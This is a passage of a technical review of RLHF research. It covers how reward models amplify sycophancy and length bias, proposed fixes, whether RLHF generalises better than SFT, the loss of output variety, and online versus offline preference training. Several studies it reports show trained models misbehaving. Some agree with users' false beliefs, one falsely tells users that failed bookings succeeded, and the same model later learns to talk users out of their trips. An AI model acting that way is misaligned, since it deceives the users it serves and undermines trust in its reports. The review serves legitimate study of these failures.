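A reward that scores corrections higher on average can discourage sycophancy under mild optimisation but encourage it under strong optimisation. Suppose every correction scores 1 and agreeing answers score 0, except for one in a hundred that scores 4. Corrections score far higher on average, and under mild optimisation, with $\beta = 1$, the odds of agreeing fall by almost half. Under stronger optimisation, with $\beta = 0.25$, they rise about 1,600-fold, because the exponential gives so much weight to the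 rare high score.

To measure how common the problem is, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions, added a user's mistaken suggestion to each, and generated 64 answers that agreed with it and 64 that corrected it. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on about 30–40% of the prompts. On those prompts, best-of-N sampling chose sycophantic answers more often as $N$ grew, while on the rest it chose them less often. A model trained with PPO was also more sycophantic overall than its SFT counterpart. The best-of-N test is stronger evidence than the PPO comparison because it varies only the number of answers the reward model selects from, without changing the model that generates them.

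Shapira and colleagues conclude that such biases originate in the learned reward and that optimisation amplifies them. They suspect that the bias is worst when people rate answers to their own questions, because a rater who holds a mistaken belief will prefer answers that confirm it. They have not tested this, but it would help explain why user feedback seems more dangerous than feedback from independent evaluators.

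Supervised data are confounded too, and an SFT model can pick up misleading cues such as a confident tone. The SFT model that Wen and colleagues started from had a cruder fault. Chandna and colleagues found that it chose answer B for 88.5% of the questions before any reinforcement learning. After PPO with the original set-up, each model favoured one letter, either A or B, and chose it about 98% of the time.

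A model that fits its SFT examples perfectly repeats such a fault about as often as the examples contain it. RLHF can make the same fault the usual response if the judge scores it highly, or remove it if the judge penalises it. Whether an error amplified this way counts as new is partly a matter of definition. The model that lied about bookings must have had some chance of lying beforehand, but a user who had never seen the lie would reasonably regard it as new.

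### How far a better judge can help

RLHF can still be useful despite these errors because developers can improve the judge, for example by asking people to compare the policy's latest answers. In the padding example, evaluators would compare padded and plain versions of the same answer and prefer each half the time. If such pairs made up half the data, a reward model that measured only length would lower its credit for length from 0.4 to about 0.18 per 100 words. One that could also detect quality might learn to ignore the padding altogether. Tien and colleagues also recommend collecting preferences in rounds, so that the data cover the situations that the policy reaches. New labels cannot correct mistakes that the evaluators themselves make, and would train the reward model to repeat them.

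Causal reward modeling is meant to break misleading correlations before the policy can exploit them. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) adds artificial pairs of answers to the training data. Some pairs differ in a feature that affects quality, and others differ only in features that should not matter. The resulting reward models consistently outperformed strong alternatives on the benchmark RewardBench and on reWordBench, which tests whether superficial changes mislead a reward model. They also chose better answers in best-of-N selection.

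*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) has the reward model separate the features that should determine the reward from those that should not. On mathematics problems, the model's average scores for answers of different lengths had a standard deviation of only 0.03. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* collects people's written reasons along with their choices, and uses the reasons to decide which features should count. Explanations similarly helped Lampinen and colleagues' agents when rewards alone could not show which feature mattered.

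*Reward Bias Substitution* mainly warns that removing one bias can leave others for the policy to exploit. It cites, among other evidence, a 2026 finding that a policy trained to exploit only length or only sycophancy became worse in both respects. A reward model that ignores length is therefore not necessarily harder to exploit overall.

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a user's false belief. They prove that the right penalty makes the smallest change to the RLHF solution that stops it from becoming more sycophantic than the starting model. They have not tested the method in training, though they cite earlier work in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy in best-of-N sampling. The method also needs a reliable detector of agreement, and the policy might learn to agree in ways that the detector misses.

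Giving the judge more information has produced the largest measured gain among these remedies. Chandna and colleagues' model reached 72% accuracy when the judge had the full passage but stayed near chance when it didn't. Adding a second judge is less dependable. Williams and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data, which often reduced the harm. In the booking task, this filtering stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the model learned to talk users out of their trips instead.

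## Does RLHF hold up better on unfamiliar inputs?

A reward model with many flaws can still train a policy that handles unfamiliar inputs better than SFT does. Kirk and colleagues made the most direct comparison of the two methods. Their 2023 experiments used models that are now far behind the best, but several later studies borrow their design. RLHF scored higher than SFT on all five of their main tests, but when the inputs became unfamiliar, its scores fell clearly less than SFT's in only one of three cases.

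### Summaries and instructions

Kirk and colleagues built all their main models from LLaMA 7B, a pretrained model with 7 billion parameters. For the summarisation task, they trained an SFT model on about 120,000 Reddit posts with summaries, and a reward model on about 64,000 human comparisons between summaries. They then trained the SFT model further with PPO. The unfamiliar inputs were news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail.

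For the instruction task, they used models that another project, AlpacaFarm, had trained from LLaMA 7B in much the same way. The familiar inputs were new instructions they generated with AlpacaFarm's method. One set of unfamiliar inputs was AlpacaEval, which collects requests from several public data sets. The other was Sequential Instructions, which contains requests with several connected steps, such as sorting a list of emotions into two categories and then justifying each choice.

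GPT-4 compared each output with a reference answer, and a model's score was the share of its outputs that GPT-4 chose over the reference. On existing human comparisons of summaries, GPT-4's choices matched people's 71.7% of the time for Reddit posts and 65.5% for news, about as often as people agree with each other.

Kirk and colleagues also tested best-of-N selection with 16 answers (best-of-16), which uses the same preference data as RLHF but no reinforcement learning. They plotted the scores as bars without printing the values, but described how the methods compared:

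| Test | Highest to lowest score | Fall from familiar inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit posts (familiar) | Best-of-16, RLHF, SFT | – |
| News articles | Best-of-16, RLHF, SFT | Similar for all three |
| AlpacaFarm instructions (familiar) | RLHF, best-of-16, SFT | – |
| AlpacaEval | RLHF, best-of-16, SFT | Similar for all three |
| Multi-step instructions | RLHF, best-of-16, SFT | Much smaller for RLHF |

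Someone choosing a model will care most about the higher scores, but a method that raises every score equally has not made the model less sensitive to changes in its inputs. The evidence that RLHF reduces this sensitivity rests on the multi-step instructions. Kirk and colleagues suggest that RLHF's advantage may grow as inputs become less familiar, but one hard test is weak evidence of a trend.

They also had GPT-4 compare the RLHF and SFT answers. In the results section, they report that RLHF's win rate against SFT was about 3.5 percentage points higher on AlpacaEval than on the familiar instructions, which would favour RLHF. But in the discussion, they write that RLHF generalised about as well as SFT or slightly worse on the easier shifts, so these comparisons don't settle whether RLHF holds up better.

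### How much the reward model explains

The reward model predicted human choices correctly for 75.8% of Reddit comparisons and 71.6% of news comparisons. People also agree with each other less about news, so Kirk and colleagues conclude that the reward model generalised almost perfectly. This matters because RLHF could have failed on news if its reward model could not tell good summaries of news articles from bad ones.

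Best-of-16 fell by the same amount as the SFT model that supplied its answers. If the reward model had become worse at choosing among those answers, best-of-16 would have fallen further. This suggests that the loss came from the SFT model writing worse summaries of news.

Best-of-16 also beat RLHF on both kinds of summary. In that task, learning from preferences was therefore enough to beat SFT on unfamiliar inputs, and reinforcement learning gave no benefit beyond what selection provided. *Does RLHF Scale?* (Hou, Du and colleagues, 2024) found a similar pattern on mathematics, science and programming problems, where PPO improved scores much less than best-of-N selection with the same reward model. With four samples per prompt, PPO raised a 9-billion-parameter model's average score on five benchmarks only from 50.7 to 52.3.

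The result was reversed on the instruction task, and Kirk and colleagues did not investigate why. One possible reason is that best-of-16 is a weak form of optimisation. It can make an answer at most 16 times as likely as it was under the SFT model, while PPO has no such limit. RLHF's lead on the multi-step instructions could therefore come from stronger optimisation of the reward, from training on its own answers, or from both.

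### Other reasons RLHF could have scored higher

The RLHF models started as the SFT models and were then trained further, on human comparisons that SFT never used. The experiment therefore measures the effect of adding RLHF to SFT. It does not show what would have happened if the same effort had gone into more or better SFT examples.

The instruction task has a further complication, because the SFT model learned from answers by text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model that had itself been trained with RLHF. Text-davinci-003 also wrote the reference answers for the familiar and multi-step instructions.

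Answer length may also affect the scores. Kirk and colleagues note that RLHF models tend to write longer answers, and that outputs in the instruction task were generally much longer than summaries. A longer answer to a multi-step request may be better because it completes every step, but it may also score higher because the judge favours detail. Kirk and colleagues did not report scores adjusted for length.

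Their small check with human judges also raises doubts about the result on news. On 25 articles, GPT-4 preferred the RLHF summary to the reference 24% of the time and the SFT summary 8% of the time. Human judges preferred each to the reference 30% of the time. The sample is too small to overturn the main result, but it gives no human support for RLHF's lead on news.

Kirk and colleagues repeated the summarisation experiment with OPT, an older family of models, at five sizes from 125 million to 6.7 billion parameters. They trained on short posts and tested on long ones, and made similar splits by sentiment and by discussion forum. At the largest size, best-of-N again scored highest on the unfamiliar posts and SFT scored lowest. Here another reward model scored the summaries. It was trained on the full set of human comparisons that the RLHF models had learned from, so it probably gave higher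 scores to methods that optimise for those preferences.

### Repeats with newer models

*An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) repeated the Reddit-to-news test with two newer models, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B, and used GPT-5-nano as the judge. It tested RLHF with both PPO and GRPO. The table shows how often the judge preferred the model's summary to the reference when all the training data came from Reddit.

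| Model and method | Reddit | News | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, SFT | 59.6% | 36.1% | 23.5 |
| Llama, PPO | 44.3% | 59.7% | −15.4 |
| Llama, GRPO | 62.6% | 58.8% | 3.8 |
| OLMo, SFT | 43.1% | 39.0% | 4.1 |
| OLMo, PPO | 48.2% | 41.7% | 6.5 |
| OLMo, GRPO | 51.1% | 42.8% | 8.3 |

Both forms of RLHF beat SFT on news with both models, by about 23 points for Llama and 3–4 points for OLMo. The gaps are less consistent, since RLHF had a much smaller gap than SFT with Llama but a larger one with OLMo. PPO's negative gap with Llama is limited evidence of robustness, because PPO made the model 15 points worse on Reddit, which Karouzos and colleagues attribute partly to PPO's known instability. GRPO's result is better evidence, because the model improved on both kinds of text.

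In another test, SFT did better than RLHF for OLMo. The models learned from answers on a Reddit forum for engineers and then answered questions from a cookery forum. OLMo scored 64.4% on the cookery questions with SFT, compared with 58.2% with PPO and 58.3% with GRPO.

Even those scores may hide a failure to adapt. When Karouzos and colleagues told the judge to penalise answers in the wrong style for the forum, Llama models trained only on the engineers' answers with SFT or DPO lost 3–4 points. When asked whether the vegetables under a roasting turkey add flavour, the DPO model wrote mostly about sticking, smoke and fire. Karouzos and colleagues report this stricter test only for SFT and DPO, so it doesn't show how RLHF would compare.

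Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, went back to LLaMA 7B and the instruction tests that Kirk and colleagues had used. They had Llama-3.1-70B judge each quality of an answer separately. For factuality, which here covers both accuracy and completeness, the share of answers at least as good as the reference fell as follows:

| Move from familiar instructions | SFT | PPO |
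|---|---|---|
| To AlpacaEval | 14.1 points | 17.3 points |
| To multi-step instructions | 0.3 points | 1.7 points |

Multi-step instructions, where Kirk and colleagues had found RLHF's clearest advantage, hardly affected the factuality of Janiak and colleagues' PPO and SFT models. Janiak's PPO model also tended to be more concise than the SFT model, whereas AlpacaFarm's PPO model had tended to write at length. Length may therefore have contributed to the earlier result, but this is uncertain because Janiak and colleagues also used a different judge and added safety data to the preference training.

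### The loss of variety

Kirk and colleagues found that RLHF's higher scores came with less varied output. They had each summarisation model write 16 summaries of each of 500 posts and measured how much the 16 differed. One measure counts distinct words and phrases, with a correction for length. Another turns each summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracts the average similarity between summaries from 1. They then took a single summary of each post and measured how much these differed from one another. The largest OPT models scored as follows:

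| Variety | SFT | RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Wording, for the same post | 0.79 | 0.07 |
| Meaning, for the same post | 0.45 | 0.06 |
| Wording, across posts | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Meaning, across posts | 0.73 | 0.73 |

The RLHF model wrote nearly the same summary of a post every time, but still wrote different summaries for different posts. With LLaMA, RLHF also slightly reduced variety across posts. Kirk and colleagues took this reduction as evidence of mode collapse, in which a model tends towards one style whatever the input. The reward model alone can't explain it, because best-of-16 was about as varied across posts as SFT, or more so. In the instruction task, they found no meaningful differences in variety, though their measures suit short texts better than long ones.

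Much of the loss of variety among answers to a single post follows from the RLHF objective, because with $\beta = 0.05$ the best policy gives nearly all its probability to the few highest-scoring answers. A larger $\beta$ should restore variety.

Kirk and colleagues tried values of $\beta$ from 0.01 to 1 and found the opposite. Stronger penalties gave less variety for each post and generally lower scores, which they do not explain. The formula for the best policy can't produce this result, so PPO probably did not reach that policy.

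Whether the loss of variety matters depends on the use. Someone who wants one reliable summary may not need several different ones, but a writer looking for ideas would. Less variety for a single input also does not show poor generalisation, since a model can give similar summaries each time it sees the same new article and still summarise it well.

The trade-off also appears in methods other than reinforcement learning. Karouzos and colleagues had a larger model write summaries of news, then trained Llama to prefer them to the original ones. On the measure of meaning, methods that learned directly from the fixed set of summaries scored 0.07–0.08, while PPO scored 0.22 and GRPO 0.25. For comparison, SFT on the Reddit summaries scored 0.46. After DPO on the larger model's summaries, about 10% of Llama's summaries followed a template beginning "The article discusses", nearly the same rate as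 in the larger model's own.

Better methods may avoid part of the trade-off. *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a version of RLHF that also rewards novelty. On MT-Bench, a set of chat questions outside the training data, models trained this way gave more varied answers and earned higher scores from GPT-4 than models trained with ordinary RLHF.

### Harmful requests

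Developers also want a model to refuse harmful requests that differ from those in its safety training. Janiak and colleagues tested this by training LLaMA 7B models on safety data from the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset, then giving them requests from that dataset and two others. The table shows how often each model gave harmful help when set to give its most likely answers. ORPO (odds ratio preference optimisation) adds a penalty for rejected answers to the ordinary SFT loss on preferred ones.

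| Method | PKU-SafeRLHF (familiar) | BeaverTails | DataAdvisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 17% | 58% | 91% |
| Best-of-16 | 13% | 54% | 88% |
| ORPO | 7% | 39% | 50% |
| PPO | 6% | 18% | 0.4% |
| DPO | 2% | 13% | 3% |

All five methods wrongly refused about 2% of requests or fewer, so PPO and DPO did not achieve this by refusing everything.

The SFT model saw no safety data, so comparing it with PPO is not a fair test of the two methods. ORPO is a better comparison because it used the same safety data as PPO in a more supervised way. Its refusals carried over much less well than PPO's. But ORPO is not plain SFT, and the study did not include an SFT model trained on good refusals.

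Comparing PPO with best-of-16 better shows what training with the reward model added. When the models sampled more freely, the SFT model gave harmful help on 91.3% of DataAdvisor requests. If each answer had an independent 8.7% chance of being safe, about 77% of requests would have at least one safe answer among 16, and a good judge could pick it. Yet best-of-16 still gave harmful help 74% of the time, compared with 2% for PPO with the same reward model. The likeliest explanation is that the SFT model's safe answers clustered on a few requests, leaving nothing safe to choose for the rest. PPO could train the model to refuse some requests, and those refusals could generalise to others. DPO did similarly well, which suggests that this transfer did not depend on reinforcement learning.

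Karouzos and colleagues trained models with SFT and RLHF on cybercrime safety data, then tested them on requests about violence. After SFT, 39–42% of responses were safe, compared with 39.5% for Llama trained with GRPO, so RLHF had no advantage. Neither result shows much about generalisation, however, because the GRPO model was safe only 43.9% of the time even on cybercrime, so it had not learned the behaviour that was supposed to transfer. These studies also tested only unfamiliar requests, not whether refusals survive later training on other tasks.

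### How reward training can make generalisation worse

Rewarding good answers on familiar inputs can damage performance elsewhere. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) describes a small model built to show this, which was taught through SFT to play two characters. "Alice" answered multiple-choice questions labelled A correctly and refused those labelled B, while "Bob" did the reverse. Apart from the labels, the questions were identical. After SFT, the model played each character about half the time.

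They then used reinforcement learning on questions with label A, rewarding correct answers. Accuracy on those questions rose from 40% to 63%, but accuracy on the same questions with label B fell from 40% to zero. Only Alice earned rewards on label A, so training made the model play Alice nearly every time. Alice refuses label B, so the model refused those questions even though it had not forgotten the answers. The same pattern appeared when the two sets contained different kinds of question.

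The example is artificial, and its reward was correctness, not human preference. But the mechanism requires only a model that already has several ways of behaving and a reward that scores them equally on the training inputs. RLHF meets the second condition whenever the reward model scores two ways of behaving equally in ordinary chats. Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude 4's good behaviour in chats did not carry over well to work with tools. This may be a milder natural case, though they attribute it mostly to a lack of suitable training data.

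### What the theory guarantees

Two recent papers prove limits on how much an RLHF policy's performance can fall beyond its training prompts. Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, study a policy trained on $n$ prompts and compare it with the best possible policy. They show that the shortfall shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so four times as many prompts halve the bound. This holds under three main assumptions:

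- The reward is linear, meaning that it is a weighted sum of fixed features of the prompt and answer.
- Training uses the true reward, with no learned reward model that could be wrong.
- The features that vary in the training data cover almost everything that can appear in any prompt or answer, and whatever they miss shrinks at least as fast as $1/n$.

The coverage assumption removes most of the difficulty of unfamiliar inputs. If news articles have a feature that never varied in Reddit posts, the theorem does not apply to them, so in practice it covers new prompts from the same source. The assumption of a true reward is just as important. If the reward is true, more optimisation steps tighten the bound, but Gao and colleagues found that optimising a learned reward for too long makes the policy worse.

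Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, drop the linear reward and allow the reward model to be wrong. One part of their bound covers the error from using the reward model on prompts and answers unlike those it learned from. The average error there is at most

$$C \times \text{typical error on the reward model's training data}, \qquad C = \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}\left[\left(\frac{p_{\text{policy}}}{p_{\text{train}}}\right)^2\right]}$$

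The typical error is the root-mean-square error. The ratio compares how common each prompt and answer is when the policy is in use with how common it was in the reward model's training data.

Suppose that 5% of the reward model's training prompts were news articles and 95% were Reddit posts, that its typical error was 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, and that the policy now summarises only news. If nothing else changes, $C$ is $\sqrt{1/0.05}$, or about 4.5, and the error could reach 0.45. This would happen if the reward model were perfect on Reddit posts and made all its mistakes on news, which counts for only 5% of the average. $C$ also grows as the policy moves towards answers that were rare in the reward model's data, so the effects of new prompts and new answers can multiply.

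The bound supports Tien and colleagues' advice to collect preferences that cover the situations the policy reaches. Hou and colleagues' experiments also support this advice, since adding varied prompts improved their reward model more than adding varied answers to the same prompts.

Neither paper analyses SFT, so neither shows that RLHF generalises better. Comparing rates doesn't settle the question either. Foster and colleagues' bound for copying a consistent expert shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, which is faster than Li and colleagues' rate, but it rests on different assumptions and measures the shortfall against the expert instead of the best policy. Tang and colleagues' bound gives no guarantee for Kirk and colleagues' move to news, because the reward model was not trained on news, which makes $C$ infinite. The reward model still judged news well, but that depended on LLaMA and its pretraining,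 and only an experiment could establish it.

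## Does preference training need fresh samples from the model?

RLHF's advantage over SFT may come partly from the human comparisons and partly from training on the model's own answers. To measure each part, researchers can give two models the same comparisons and let only one train on new answers it generates. Ordinary DPO is offline because it uses a fixed set of answer pairs, while PPO-style RLHF is online because it keeps sampling new answers from the model. DPO can also run online if a reward model picks a better and a worse answer from the model's new samples. Online training has done better in most tests, though the samples did not always have to come from the latest version of the model.

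### Covering every good answer or committing to one

The KL divergence between a model's distribution $p$ and a target distribution $q$ depends on which of them comes first:

$$\text{forward: } \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \sum_y q(y)\log\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}, \qquad \text{reverse: } \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

The forward KL averages over the target's answers, so it is large when the model rarely gives an answer that the target gives often. SFT minimises the forward KL, with the example answers as the target. The reverse KL averages over the model's own answers, so it is large when the model often gives answers that the target rarely gives. RLHF minimises the reverse KL to the best policy $\pi^*$, and estimating this directly requires samples from the current model.

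Suppose a prompt has two good answers, A and B, and a muddled mixture of them, C. The table compares two imperfect models with the target.

| | A | B | C | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 49.5% | 49.5% | 1% | 0 | 0 |
| Spread-out model | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0.36 | 0.91 |
| Committed model | 98% | 1% | 1% | 1.59 | 0.63 |

The spread-out model has the lower forward KL, even though it gives the muddled answer a third of the time, while the committed model has the lower reverse KL, even though it almost never gives B. This is why training on the forward KL is called mode-covering and training on the reverse KL is called mode-seeking, where a mode is a peak in the distribution.

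A large language model could match both peaks, so one might expect the choice to make no difference. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, show that it still affects the route. For a model with a separate adjustable score for each answer, one small training step changes an answer's score in proportion to $q - p$ under the forward KL, and to $p\,[\log(q/p) + \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)]$ under the reverse KL. If the model currently gives A 30% of the time, B 10% and C 60%, the changes are:

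| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | +0.20 | +0.40 | −0.59 |
| Reverse KL | +0.79 | +0.37 | −1.17 |

The forward step raises B most, because B is furthest below its target. The reverse step favours A, the good answer that the model already gives more often, and pushes C down twice as hard. Either method would eventually reach the target, but developers usually stop training long before that.

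### Fresh samples and pushing down bad answers

PPO trains on samples from the current model. It also makes below-average answers less likely, which Tajwar and colleagues call a negative gradient. Offline DPO uses only the negative gradient, and SFT on the preferred answers uses neither.

The first experiments used a toy problem to study the ingredients of preference training separately. Each answer was a string of ten tokens, and the reward was known exactly. With the same total number of samples in every run, small batches from the latest policy gave better results than large batches that became outdated as the policy changed. The difference was much smaller when the starting policy already wrote the best strings often.

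They then trained language models to write answers of a certain length, using reward models learned from comparisons:

| What the reward favoured | How common good answers were at the start | Effect of fresher samples on PPO | Offline DPO against SFT on preferred answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answers | Rare | Better and faster | DPO much better |
| Short answers, with comparisons mostly between very short ones | Rare | Better, by a wider margin | DPO much better |
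| Answers of average length | Common | Little difference | Similar |

Fresher samples also helped two other reward-based methods in tests on general instructions with a 1.4-billion-parameter model. Offline DPO improved models much more than SFT on the preferred answers did, both in those tests and on a larger data set. Part of RLHF's advantage over SFT could therefore come from learning what to avoid, which needs no new samples.

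In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, a side effect of the negative gradient was that DPO made the preferred answers less likely as well as the rejected ones, so probability moved to answers outside the comparisons. In a 7-billion-parameter model trained on pairs that differed more in quality, DPO made the preferred answers more likely.

The two ingredients worked best together. In the length tests where good answers were rare, online DPO beat offline DPO, PPO and supervised training on the model's own best samples.

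### The gap at an equal distance from the starting model

An online method might look better only because it moves the model further from the SFT model. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) therefore compared models at the same KL divergence from the SFT model. The online and offline methods used the same loss, identity preference optimisation (a close relative of DPO), so only the source of the answer pairs differed. As in Gao and colleagues' experiments, a "gold" model took the place of human judges.

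The researchers, from Google DeepMind, used four public data sets on summaries, helpfulness, chat and harmlessness. On all four, performance rose and then fell as training went on, and the online method reached a higher peak. Its lead was larger for summaries and helpfulness than for the other two. The researchers tried many settings for the offline method and barely tuned the online one, so any bias from tuning should have favoured the offline method.

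They then tested five explanations:

- **The online samples are more varied than the fixed data.** Differences in variety did not convincingly explain the gap.
- **The fixed answers are too poor.** Differences in their quality did not explain it either.
- **Offline models are worse at telling good answers from bad.** They were better at this than the online models, yet they wrote worse answers.
- **The fault lies in losses that contrast two answers.** The gap remained with a loss closer to SFT.
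- **Larger models would close the gap.** It remained as the models grew.

Data from a model close to the one in training did help the offline method, and using such data resembles the first stage of online training. The experiments did not use the leading models of the time, which Tang and colleagues say could affect the conclusions.

### What a fixed set of comparisons leaves open

Suppose the starting model gives answers A and B half the time each and almost never gives C, so the data contain only comparisons between A and B. The DPO loss then depends only on how many times more likely A is than B. A model that gives A two-thirds of the time and B one-third has the same loss as a model that gives A 2% of the time, B 1% and C 97%, so the data don't rule out the second model.

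Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, analyse this problem in terms of coverage, which measures how well the data represent the answers a trained model might give. If the comparisons come from the starting model, the condition is

$$\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \le C \quad\text{for every prompt } x \text{ and answer } y$$

"The Importance of Online Data: Understanding Preference Fine-tuning via Coverage" proves that DPO can't guarantee a good result unless the preference data covers the responses of every policy $\pi$ that training could produce (global coverage). RLHF needs the data to cover only policies within some KL divergence of the starting model (local coverage). Local coverage is enough for RLHF because it measures the KL penalty on new samples. If the model begins to give a response that the data doesn't cover, that response appears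 in the samples and the penalty rises.

This protection has limits. If the starting model gave C once in a million attempts, the model that gives C 97% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 from it. With $\beta = 0.05$, the penalty would be only 0.7 points of reward, so training could still produce that model if the reward model overrated C by one point. Song and colleagues acknowledge that their $C$ can be very large even when the KL divergence is bounded.

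Their theorem is about what a method can guarantee. DPO may still do well without a guarantee, as it did in Janiak and colleagues' tests with harmful requests.

Song and colleagues also tested a hybrid method, HyPO, which applies the DPO loss to the fixed comparisons and measures the KL penalty on new, unscored samples from the model. HyPO beat plain DPO on summaries and chat benchmarks, so fresh samples help partly because they can be used to detect when the model has drifted, even when they are unscored.

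### How sampling can help without adding information

A reward model trained on a fixed set of comparisons has no information about people's preferences beyond those comparisons and what it learned in pretraining. Using it to score new samples from the policy adds no new human feedback. DPO starts from the same comparisons and pretrained model, so RLHF appears to reach the same result with more steps.

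In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove that RLHF and direct training on the comparisons have the same solutions under ideal conditions. The proof assumes that policies and reward models can represent the same set of scoring rules, and that training always finds the best fit.

In practice they did not give the same results. Swamy and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts, using the DPO loss throughout. For the online runs, they sampled 25 summaries of each post and trained on the reward model's favourite and least favourite. A later version of *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* gives the share of summaries that GPT-4o preferred to human-written ones:

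| Training | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| SFT, then offline DPO | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| The same, with two passes through the data | 52.2% | – |
| SFT, then online DPO | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| SFT, offline DPO, then online DPO | 59.3% | 59.4% |

The online runs took as many training steps as the offline runs they were compared with. The number of samples doesn't explain the gap, because using almost three times as many prompts raised the smaller model's online score only from 56.1% to 56.6%. The variety of the original comparisons doesn't explain it either, because online DPO still raised the score of the offline DPO model from 56.8% to 65.2% when all of those comparisons came from the SFT model.

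Swamy and colleagues favour an explanation based on a generation-verification gap, meaning that judging a finished answer is easier than producing a good one. In their maze example, a judge needs to know only that a route should reach the exit without crossing a wall, while a policy producing the route needs to know the right direction at every junction. The rules of the maze determine those directions, but someone still has to work them out.

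A language model faces a similar problem at each token. The best policy's probability for the next token is

$$\pi^*(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \;\propto\; \sum_{y \text{ that begin with } y_{\le t}} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The sum runs over every complete answer that could follow from that token. A reward model only has to learn $r$, the score of a finished answer. DPO computes its score from the token probabilities, so it has to learn the results of all these sums directly from the comparisons.

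If the reward $r$ is simple, a few comparisons may be enough to learn it. Reinforcement learning then finds a policy that is best for $r$, so it searches only among policies that are best for some simple reward. DPO searches among all policies, including many that fit the data equally well but are best only for complicated rewards. RLHF can therefore make better use of the same comparisons without adding any information to them.

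### Tests of the judging explanation

If judging summaries is easier than writing them, a small reward model should be good enough for a large policy. Swamy and colleagues found that a reward model with 1.4 billion parameters did about as well as one with 6.9 billion at choosing among summaries from a 6.9-billion-parameter model.

The explanation also predicts that online training should lose its advantage when judging is as hard as writing. They tested this in two ways:

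- They asked for two-word summaries, which make writing much simpler. Adding a round of online DPO raised the win rate only from 21.9% to 23.2%, compared with a rise of almost 10 points for full summaries with the same size of model.
- They rewarded overlap with a particular human-written summary that the model could not see. A perfect judge would need to know that summary's text, and could then simply copy it. Online DPO scored 0.352 on this measure and offline DPO 0.354.

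Both results match the prediction, but other explanations fit them too. There are far fewer possible two-word summaries than full ones, so a fixed set of comparisons covers a larger share of them, and Song and colleagues' theory would also predict a smaller gap. In the second test, the reward model may have scored summaries inaccurately because it wasn't given the human summary.

The gap should also depend on the amount of data, because with unlimited comparisons DPO would learn the right policy directly and the gap should vanish. In the first version of the paper, online DPO's lead stayed at 10–12 points when the researchers varied the size of the data set. They conclude that summarisation needs far more comparisons than they had. They may be right, but the prediction remains untested.

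They also expect online training to have a larger advantage in long conversations and in tasks that require planning, but did not test either. Their experiments used new posts of the same kind as those in training, so the results do not show that fresh samples make a model more robust to unfamiliar inputs.

### New judgements as well as new samples

The argument that sampling adds no information holds only if the judge stays fixed. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner that gets a fresh preference for each new pair of answers, so each round can make the next one more informative. If the starting model gives the best answer 1% of the time, only about 2% of random pairs contain it. If the first round raises that probability to 20%, 36% of the next pairs contain it.

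They prove how much this can save in a simplified setting, where fixed features of the prompt and answer determine the policy and the preferences follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly. To bring the error down to $\varepsilon$, the number of comparisons grows roughly as

$$\text{online: } C\log\frac{1}{\varepsilon}, \qquad \text{offline, in the worst case: } \frac{C}{\varepsilon^2}$$

Here $C$ measures how poorly the model's initial samples may cover the target. Ignoring constants, the online learner needs about $2.3C$ comparisons to reach an error of 0.1, and the offline learner needs $100C$. Kim and colleagues also report that online DPO beat offline DPO in practical alignment tasks and improved steadily from round to round.

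This is a stronger case for active learning than the experiments with a fixed reward model, because the learner's choices determine what information it gets about people's preferences. But the querying doesn't have to be continuous, since Kim and colleagues also describe a more deliberate way of choosing the pairs, partly before training, that needs only two rounds and no longer depends on how well the starting model covers the target.

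### Answers from another model

If fresh samples help because they resemble what the model would write, another model's answers should help less. *CROCO* (Zhang, Basirat and Elliott, 2026) tested this while extending preference training to several European languages. EuroLLM, a 9-billion-parameter model, wrote 64 answers to each prompt. A reward model chose the best of these and a distinctly worse one, and EuroLLM then trained on the pairs with DPO.

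Training EuroLLM on its own answers improved its scores on a set of language tests in 10 of 14 comparisons, by up to 3.6 points. When the answers came from aya, a model with 3 billion parameters, the largest gain was 1.7 points, and many scores stayed flat or fell slightly.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the source of the answers matters, not their quality. The evidence for this is weaker than those two maximum gains suggest. When they trained one model on all seven languages, its average gain was 0.4 points with its own answers and 0.2 with aya's. Aya is also smaller, and the researchers sampled its answers with much less randomness, which probably left less difference between the best and worst of the 64. They did not try answers from a stronger model, which would have helped separate quality from source.

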